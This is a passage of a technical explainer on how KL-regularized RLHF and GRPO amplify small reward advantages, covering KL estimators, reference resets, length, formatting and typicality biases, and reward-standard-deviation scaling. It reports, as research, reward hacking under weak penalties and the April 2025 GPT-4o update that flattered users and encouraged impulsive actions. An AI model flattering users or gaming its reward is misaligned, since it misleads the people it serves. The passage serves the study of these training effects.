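The standard penalty is a *reverse KL*, which averages over the policy's own answers, so it increases little when the policy abandons answers that the reference policy often gives. Dropping answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. *Forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), looks like a natural remedy because it averages over the reference policy's answers and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability.

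To find the optimum under forward KL, set the derivative of the objective to the same constant Λ for every answer: r + β π_ref/π = Λ. This gives the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues analyze,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is slightly above the highest reward, by whatever amount makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β shrinks, Λ moves toward the highest reward, and the answers that earn it take nearly all the probability.

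If only the feature affects the reward, forward KL in the 60:40 example puts the feature in 55% of answers at β = 0.2, compared with 29% under reverse KL, and in 77% at β = 0.1, compared with 75%. Forward KL limits the feature better only when β is very small, because the share of answers without the feature then falls roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. At β = 0.01, about 2% of answers still lack the feature under forward KL, while practically none would under reverse KL.

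In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a related result about strategies, which are groups of answers that training makes more or less likely together. Once the best strategy's reward advantage divided by β passes a finite threshold, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on that strategy. This holds whether the penalty uses KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly with either penalty and without one.

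Other experiments favor forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties to make the model keep rehearsing its original answers. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics with a small model, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. These results are compatible with the formula, since a strong enough penalty of either kind preserves variety. None of these experiments counted how often a slightly rewarded stylistic feature appeared.

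### What the code penalizes

Training code cannot sum the KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from rollouts. The simplest estimator, K1, is log(π/π_ref) at each sampled token. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. K3 is never negative and is less noisy. Both give the right divergence on average, but the gradient that updates the parameters depends on whether the estimate is put in the reward or the loss. PPO-style code usually subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO-style code adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

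Adding K1 to the loss applies no KL penalty on average, whatever the value of β. Its average gradient is Σ π ∇log π, which equals Σ ∇π, and this is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Adding K3 to the loss gives −Σ π_ref ∇log π for each token, which is the gradient of *forward* KL. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident for this reason.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations on mathematics problems with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The middle column below gives the average effect on a one-token answer, where the algebra is simplest.

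| Estimator and position | What the penalty does | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Lowers forward KL | Stable |

K1 in the reward also led to better accuracy, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set.

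Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that common loss-based KL penalties ignore how earlier tokens affect later ones. Suppose a policy has learned to open explanations with "Think of it as a", and the reference policy is much less likely to follow those words with "goblin". The penalty at "goblin" makes that word less likely there, but it does not discourage the opening that led to it. Readers can therefore infer little from a reported β about how strongly a run resists a feature, unless the report also gives the estimator and whether it is applied in the reward or the loss.

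### When the model cannot reach the ideal policy

So far the optimum has been the exact exponential tilt, which a language model may be unable to represent. Dymetman examines this case using a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference policy with its invalid answers removed, so it keeps the full variety of valid answers. A model that writes one token after another may not be able to match this distribution. Researchers suspect this can happen even when an answer only has to contain a particular word to be valid.

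The model then has to settle for a policy within its reach. For any two such policies, the difference in the objective is

(difference in the fraction of valid answers) − β · (difference in KL).

When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small enough, the objective favors whichever policy produces valid answers more often, however far it has moved from the reference policy. A model can easily make nearly all its outputs valid by memorizing one valid answer, but it is hard for it to reproduce the full range of valid answers in the right proportions. A small β therefore favors concentrated policies, even though the ideal policy is varied.

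Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone, even though starting with 0 earned no reward of its own. The ideal policy gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences that are not simple repetitions.

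A model conditioned on all the earlier tokens also collapsed at small β when training began from the reference policy. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided this, so the collapse depends partly on the path training takes. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and a 27-sequence example cannot show how large the effect is in a language model.

### Moving the reference policy

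The calculations above also assume that the reference policy stays fixed. Some developers periodically replace it with the latest version of the model, which lets training continue after the penalty has begun to hold it back. If each round reaches its optimum, the tilts add together:

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After k rounds, the exponent is kr/β, the same as after a single round at β/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) both prove this equivalence.

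At β = 1, one round raises the 60:40 feature from 5% to 7%, and ten rounds raise it to 75%. Each round multiplies the feature's odds by 1.5, but adds a KL divergence of at most about 0.02 nats from that round's reference policy. The ten divergences add up to 0.14 nats, one twelfth of the KL divergence for the same change measured against the original model. A developer who looked only at the KL within each round would see almost no movement.

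In practice, training rounds fall short of the optimum, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* bounds the effect. The part of the bound that comes from being tied to the initial policy shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, but a separate term for inaccurate updates remains. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a fixed reference policy keeps the search near the initial model, whereas one updated every round limits the size of each step but does not penalize how far the model ends up from where it started. Changes can also accumulate through a different mechanism, when successive models are trained on earlier models' outputs.

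Resets can still improve a model. Ackermann and colleagues found that summarization policies trained with resets had a higher true reward at the same reward-model score. They attribute this to resets leading training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. This helps against over-optimization, but it doesn't stop training from amplifying a feature that people do slightly prefer.

A second penalty tied to the original model limits the accumulation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*) used one for image generators, where a reference that followed the model too closely had let the model drift and exploit the reward. The same mathematics applies to a feature in text. If this fixed penalty has weight β₀, the total rise in the feature's log-odds approaches Δ/β₀ as the rounds continue, the same rise that the fixed penalty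 would allow on its own.

### What the penalty does achieve

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), in arguing that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, proves that with any β above zero, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce. This guarantee is weak in practice because that probability can be too small for the answer ever to appear. But the penalty also keeps training stable. When Çağatan and Akgün replaced it with an entropy bonus, every run of their 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized and failed to beat the SFT model, even at low learning rates. With the KL penalty, the same model trained well at a higher rate. *SAGE* (2026) reports that past attempts to preserve variety in reasoning models by weakening the penalty often led to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy.

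A large β also limits amplification, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it only opposes the pressure from the reward and needs careful tuning. To keep the 60:40 feature at or below 10% of answers, β must be at least 0.54. Under the normal approximation, the rest of the reward can then rise by only 1.8 standard deviations, about the gain from picking the best of 16 samples. The same β limits gains in accuracy, clarity and every other rewarded quality, unless developers add a penalty aimed at particular traits, such as changes in the model's persona. Lambert and colleagues found this trade-off when training TMax, a model that carries out tasks in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and their final recipe set β to zero.

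## Where do the small reward advantages come from?

The 60:40 preference in the running example is within the range researchers have measured for real features. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that in three open preference datasets, the longer of two answers was preferred in 56–63% of pairs. Measured preferences for particular words are smaller. Some features also earn extra reward because the reward model, or a language model used in place of human raters, scores them higher than people would.

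### Overused words

Readers noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". To find more of them, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct version had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences in a corpus of 2.3 million words, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

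They then tested whether raters like such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, each about 105 words long. The abstracts in a pair covered the same content, but one used many more of the words that the Instruct model favors. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After careless participants were excluded, raters preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.10 for the whole set of words, so the gap for any one of them is probably smaller.

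The evidence for even this gap is weaker than it looks, because the main test (p < 0.01) treated all ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, had a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

Raters chose the version containing "nuanced" 46.6% of the time, whereas they chose the wordier version in the other pairs 54.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" stood out, as "delve" had in an earlier experiment with 201 participants in India, which they reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Raters who recognize a chatbot's vocabulary may dislike words that earlier raters liked, so an experiment run today may not recover the preferences that shaped the early models.

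If the gap is 0.10, it multiplies a word's odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by 6.8 at β = 0.05. The 29-fold rise of "underscore" would need a β of about 0.03. Either optimization was very strong or something besides this preference contributed to the rise. Comparing Base with Instruct cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of the instruction tuning before it.

### Length and layout

The preference for longer answers is larger and varies with the source of the labels. In Singhal and colleagues' data, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in a set of technical questions labeled by upvotes, and 63.1% in a set of synthetic comparisons.

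The reward models trained on these labels depended on length far more than such percentages suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical questions and 0.67 for the synthetic set. Length therefore accounted for 52%, 30% and 45% of the variance in reward (the squares of the correlations), so its reward share was no longer small by this stage.

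One reason is that the reward models had learned little besides length. The WebGPT model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of pairs, while always picking the longer one would have been right in 55.7%. During training, the models stayed unsure about most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. Since little else affects a weak reward model's scores, an easily detected feature can have a large reward share even if its reward gap is modest.

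These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the pattern has since changed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model favored wordy answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated against wordiness, penalized them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer outscored a longer correct one.

Formatting has a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a given format and removed it, leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87.25%, with emojis 86.75% and with lists 75.75%. In datasets of real comparisons, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, but showed no similar preference for emojis and links. Replacing human raters with a model can therefore introduce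 reward gaps that human ratings would not produce.

Very little data is enough to create a small reward advantage. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, and the reward model they trained on the rest favored lists in 51% of matched pairs. Adding about 100 pairs (equal to 0.14% of the dataset) in which only the preferred answer had a list raised this to 71.5%. Adding ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. In the added pairs, the list was the only difference that could explain the label. In ordinary data, answers with lists also differ in other ways, so the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

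### What the reward model adds

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compared people's preferences with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had list-style formatting, that answer was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. On pairs written to differ mainly in this formatting, the models favored the list-style version 89.5% of the time.

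The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% does not necessarily mean that the reward model exaggerated the preference in the labels. A label rate of 65.5% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would add 0.64 to every structured answer, so it would score the structured version higher in *all* matched pairs. The percentage measures how consistently the reward model favors a feature, not how large the gap is. The same caution applies to the percentages for GPT-4 Turbo.

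Opposite preferences in people and reward models are better evidence of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 matched pairs for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for structure, because people liked the structured version too.

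These errors can be large enough for a reward model to score an incorrect answer above a correct one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork and tested it on correct and incorrect answers, each written in a short, a detailed and a formatted version. When both answers had the same style, the model scored the correct one higher 70.6% of the time. This rose to 87.6% when the correct answer had the richer style and fell to 42.4%, worse than chance, when the incorrect answer did.

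### Typicality

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general source of reward gaps. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor text that is *typical*, meaning text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability. The paper writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

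where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the exponential tilt gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true/β) · π_ref(y|x)^(α/β).

The ε term has dropped out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Collecting the powers of π_ref leaves

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

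Any typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, so when two answers are equally useful, tuning makes the more likely one even more likely relative to the other. This cannot explain the goblins, because the bias favors what the model already writes often, but it could explain why tuned models repeat the same few jokes and plots.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model of which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α as 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07.

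With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7. An answer twice as likely as an equally useful alternative would become about 100 times as likely. But this calculation mixes two units. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average *per token*. For answers of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent that follows from the fitted reward is

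γ = 1 + α/(βT).

At 200 tokens, γ is 1.03, so the answer that was twice as likely becomes 2.04 times as likely. For a 15-token joke, γ would be about 1.4, but this assumes that an α fitted on HelpSteer's answers applies to jokes, which it may not. When the answers differ in length, no single γ describes the change.

The scale of the reward also matters. The regression measures α in log-odds of one helpfulness rating exceeding another, but a real run may use a reward with different units. Some developers divide rewards by their standard deviation during training, which changes α/β even if raters' preferences stay the same. The reference policy is also usually an SFT model, not one of the base models in the regression. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect, γ above 1, but can't be used to determine the value of γ in a real run.

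A per-token bias can still matter for a style that many answers share. In the HelpSteer pairs, a one-standard-deviation increase in typicality, about 0.6 nats per token, raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47, close to the 1.5 odds of the 60:40 preference. If formulaic answers as a group have that advantage over unusual ones, the tilt multiplies their odds by more than 30 at β = 0.1.

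How much of α comes from typicality itself is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, and clear answers may also be more predictable. Length may contribute too. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short texts can look atypical just because their first tokens are hard to predict. The one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token without its prompt, compared with averages of about 2 for stories scored with their prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took the prompt into account, but their regression has no term for length.

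They also checked four preference datasets with five base models, this time without matching on correctness. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 51.6–61.7% of pairs. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, 51.6% is not clearly above chance. Models also supplied some of the labels.

Evidence from model judges is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored answers to which they assigned higher probability, and that this accounted for 61% of their apparent preference for answers from their own model family. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of 7-billion-parameter models judge pairs of short stories, holding length fixed. One family's base model leaned toward the more predictable story by about 6 percentage points per nat per token, whereas an α of 0.57 would correspond to about 14 points near an even split. The other family showed no such lean. Preference training, which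 they had suspected would strengthen the judges' lean toward predictable writing, increased it by an estimated less than one point for every trained judge, and by at most about 5 points even on the most dissimilar pairs. Typicality bias probably differs with the task and the judge, so a developer would have to measure it for each.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

User ratings are another source of reward, and they may have contributed to the April 2025 GPT-4o update, after which the model praised a user for claiming to be a prophet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and saw within two days that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began returning to the earlier version the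 next day.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in a statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

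A small change in weights can have this effect because the combined reward gap is the weighted sum of each signal's gap. OpenAI has not published its weights or gaps, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal has a gap of −0.2 for agreement and the thumbs signal has one of +0.3. The combined gap is −0.05 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and +0.05 with equal weights. At β = 0.05, the odds of agreement fall to 0.37 times their original value with the unequal weights and rise to 2.7 times with the equal ones. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed the thumbs signal and trained again.

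OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than that of some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's user tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a bias in that feedback would have made the model look better in testing as well as changing it in training.

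In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, human raters chose the flattering version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who used such models to label data would therefore reward flattery more than one who used these human raters.

### Why pairwise labels cannot tell the causes apart

If each measured preference were entirely due to the feature, it would translate directly into a reward gap and a change in odds:

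| Difference between the answers | Source | Preferred | Reward gap | Odds multiplied at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More overused words | Juzek and Ward | 52.4% | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Jargon | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 54.4% | 0.18 | 6 |
| Greater length (WebGPT) | Singhal and colleagues | 55.7% | 0.23 | 10 |
| Typicality, one standard deviation | Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 59% | 0.35 | 33 |
| List-style formatting | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 65.5% | 0.64 | 610 |

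Only the first row comes from an experiment that varied the feature while trying to hold the rest of the text fixed. In the other rows, answers with the feature may have won because they were better in some other way. Labels record only which answer won, so they can be the same whether raters like lists or are indifferent to them but the answers with lists happen to be more complete.

A reward model reads the answers, so in principle it could give completeness its own credit and lists none. It fails to do so when quality is harder to detect than the feature. Let d be the difference in average quality between answers with and without the feature, and let λ be the reliability of the reward model's measure of quality, meaning the fraction of that measure's variance within each group that reflects real differences. In a linear regression, the gap that the model learns is

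learned gap = Δ + (1 − λ) · d,

and a Bradley–Terry fit behaves similarly. If raters are indifferent to lists (Δ = 0), answers with lists are better by 0.5 on average, and λ is 0.6, the reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.2. At β = 0.1 this multiplies their odds by 7.4. More labels of the same kind help only if they make the reward model better at measuring quality.

The bonus for lists does little harm as long as lists and quality go together, and it even improves the reward model's predictions. But the policy can add a list to a poor answer and still get the bonus, so a real sign of quality becomes an error that training exploits. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained to favor the word "AI" learned its bonus in this way.

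Matched pairs, which differ in little besides one feature, help show whether people want that feature or it just tends to accompany quality. People seem to want list formatting, at least in single answers, because they favor it even when little else differs. Jargon seems more likely to just accompany quality, since the Skywork labels favored it but people liked it less once Bharadwaj and colleagues had isolated it. Length is a mixture of the two. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which removing reward models' length bias more than doubled their errors on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. Flattery may also be a mixture. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, found that people did reward sycophancy, but pooling all the preferences made the reward look more than twice as large as it was.

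Regression on existing votes is easier than making matched pairs, but less conclusive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* analyzed votes from a site where visitors compare two models' answers, and estimated a coefficient of 0.238 for length, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The site's operator, now called Arena, warns that its style analysis is observational. For instance, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient may reflect the improvement in quality.

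Some influences on a vote are not in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, notes that users may judge a faster answer to be more fluent or reliable. A reward model gets no information about the delay, but it can learn to reward whatever wording the faster models tend to use. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that stress also affects raters' votes, but it offers no measurements. If stress pushes many raters toward the same kind of answer, such as one that offers emotional validation early, averaging their votes will not remove the shift.

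## Why does training concentrate on one pattern when rewards are nearly equal?

At the KL-penalized optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy. Training runs often depart from this ratio because they stop before the optimum, estimate each update from a few rollouts, and often rescale the rewards. As a result, one pattern can take over even when others receive nearly the same reward.

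### How an advantage grows over training

Imagine a training step that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the total to 1. After k steps the multiplier is exp(kηr). This is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(kη), so without a KL penalty, longer training has the same effect as a smaller β. Doubling the number of steps squares the factor by which a feature's odds rise. With a penalty, the rise levels off. If t = kη is the amount of training, then

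rise in the feature's log-odds = (Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt)),

which is about Δt at first and approaches Δ/β, the rise at the optimum.

An ordinary policy-gradient step also depends on how often each answer turns up. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* works this out for a policy with one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each possible outcome. An outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Outcome i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the samples, and each of these samples raises its logit in proportion to its advantage aᵢ. The effects of the other samples cancel because advantages average to zero, so the logit grows at the rate pᵢaᵢ. The log-ratio of two outcomes is the difference between their logits, and therefore

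d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The paper's abstract describes this growth as linear in the reward difference, but the theorem also includes the current probabilities, which matter a lot for rare features. Treat "has the feature" and "lacks the feature" as the two outcomes. Their advantages are (1 − p)Δ and −pΔ, so the feature's log-odds grow at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. This is slow for a rare feature and fastest at 50%. Starting from a base rate of 5%, the 60:40 feature then spreads as follows:

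| Amount of training t | Multiplicative steps, no penalty | Multiplicative steps, β = 0.1 | Plain gradient, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 64% | 16% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 74% | 82% |

The unit of training differs between the two kinds of step, so only the shape of each column matters. With the plain gradient, the feature's frequency hardly changes for a long time and then rises quickly. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, and its optimizer rescales the gradient, so a real run may not follow any of these columns. Still, in a run without a penalty, a feature that is rare at the halfway point may be common by the end.

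A weak reward signal mostly slows this process. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In their model, any J above zero eventually drives out the wrong answers, and a smaller J only makes this take longer. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code, adding artificial errors to the checker. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

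The same mathematics applies to a feature if "correct" means "has the feature". Suppose a judge approves 52% of answers with a list and 48% of similar answers without one. J is 0.04, and without a KL penalty the model predicts that every answer will eventually contain a list. The coding runs lasted only two passes through the training data, so they are better evidence that training moves in the predicted direction than that it reaches the predicted endpoint.

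### Why the more common answer wins

The growth formula also explains why the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. If two answers have the same advantage a, the log of their probability ratio, log(pᵢ/pⱼ), changes at the rate a(pᵢ − pⱼ). When both are better than average, a is positive, so the ratio shifts further toward the more common answer. This requires some worse answers from which the good ones can take probability. If all answers have the same reward, a is zero and nothing changes.

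*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in GRPO when a checker marks each rollout right or wrong and there is no KL penalty. An "answer" here is a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, since two long solutions almost never match word for word. With K rollouts per prompt, an answer of probability p appears Kp times on average. Every correct rollout in a group gets the same advantage, so a common correct answer receives a larger total update than a rare one. The common answer then makes up even more of the next group. Eventually the rare answer appears less than once per group on average, and most updates don't include it. In groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups.

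An answer that isn't sampled tends to lose probability, because the sampled correct answers gain and all the probabilities must sum to 1. It can still gain probability when an update mostly lowers the probability of a common wrong answer.

Lochab and colleagues built a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and trained it for 300 steps with five random seeds from each of three starting points. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate the other two in all five runs. The entropy among the correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum, which means the dominant output had roughly 96% of their combined probability. When the ratio started closer to even, at 1.5:1.2:1, the initial leader again dominated in all five runs, and the entropy ended at 32% of its maximum.

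One output also came to dominate in every run that started from exactly equal probabilities. The first output dominated in three runs, and each of the other two dominated in one. The growth formula predicts that equally likely outputs stay equally likely, so chance differences in the early samples must have made one output more likely than the others.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. Because the rewards were equal, the first destination's only advantage was that the policy reached it more often.

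In this cycle, a rare strategy for one mathematical problem may disappear because few rollouts for that problem contain it, but a feature such as a bulleted list can appear in answers to many prompts. In their language-model runs, Lochab and colleagues used 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step. A feature in 1% of answers would appear about five times in each batch, so training would continue to reinforce it.

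Small reward gaps are also easier to learn when many prompts share the feature. In the earlier example, where lists have a base rate of 20% and a reward gap of 0.1, other differences between answers hide the list's effect within any one group. Those differences push the frequency of lists up on some prompts and down on others, while the reward for lists always pushes it up. Averaged over 2,500 rollouts, the gap is two standard errors above zero, and a run with 512 rollouts per step collects that many in about five steps.

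### What sampling noise does on its own

Random sampling can reduce entropy even when the rewards are equal and neither answer starts out more likely. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and an update raises one of them, chosen at random, to 60%. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, each answer's probability is still 50%. But in either case entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and further updates can push the probabilities further apart.

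Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a general version for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, each with a reward of 1. The average update is zero, but the expected entropy still falls at each step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. The proof also covers a reward of −1 for every sample, which is surprising because training then lowers the probability of common answers most often.

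This kind of noise doesn't make any particular feature more common on average. It can explain why one run loses variety, but if the same word spreads in several independent runs, a reward gap or a high base rate is a more likely cause.

GRPO removes much of this noise by subtracting the group's average reward. If all rollouts in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and there is no update. Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell less in their experiments with methods that estimate advantages this way. But a reward model rarely gives eight answers identical scores, and the next step in GRPO can turn even tiny differences into large advantages.

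### Dividing by the standard deviation

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose six of eight rollouts score 0.90 and two score 0.91. The average is 0.9025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the advantages are −0.0025/0.00433 = −0.58 for the six and 0.0075/0.00433 = +1.73 for the two. Scores of 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, because the size of the difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, but this makes little difference unless the constant is comparable to 0.004.

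When only one feature distinguishes the rewards in a group and a fraction f of the rollouts have it, the difference in advantage is 1/√(f(1 − f)), whatever the reward gap. With f = 0.25, the difference is 2.31, because rollouts with the feature have an advantage of +1.73 and those without it have −0.58. At the same f, a feature worth 0.01 therefore has the same effect on the update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Rad and colleagues derive a similar expression for their imperfect checker, J divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

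In most groups, other qualities affect the scores too, so the effect of the division depends on how much those qualities still vary. Take a feature with a reward gap of 0.1 that appears in a quarter of answers:

| Standard deviation of the rest of the reward | Feature's reward share | Feature's gap after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 1.5 |

Early in training, some answers are much better than others, and the feature contributes little to the advantages. Once nearly all answers are accurate and clear, the same reward gap from the feature accounts for much of the difference between them. Without the division, the feature's absolute push would stay at 0.1 while the push from quality faded, but the division makes the feature's push about fifteen times stronger. A reward share measured before training can therefore greatly underestimate the feature's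 influence near the end.

Dividing the reward by its standard deviation s can also weaken the KL penalty. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, it isn't divided, so maximizing E[r]/s − β · KL is the same as maximizing E[r] − βs · KL. For the scores of 0.90 and 0.91, a β of 0.05 acts like a β of about 0.0002. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division scales both equally and the penalty keeps its relative strength.

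Developers divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards to keep updates similar in size when some prompts have much more varied rewards than others. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so a difference of 0.01 stays at 0.01. Lochab and colleagues' 2026 GRPO baseline still divided, but its rewards were all 0 or 1, so a pair like 0.90 and 0.91 could not occur. Such pairs occur with graded scores from reward models, which also favor lists or flattery. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch would amplify small differences less, because prompts with varied rewards would keep the denominator large.

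### The covariance formula for entropy

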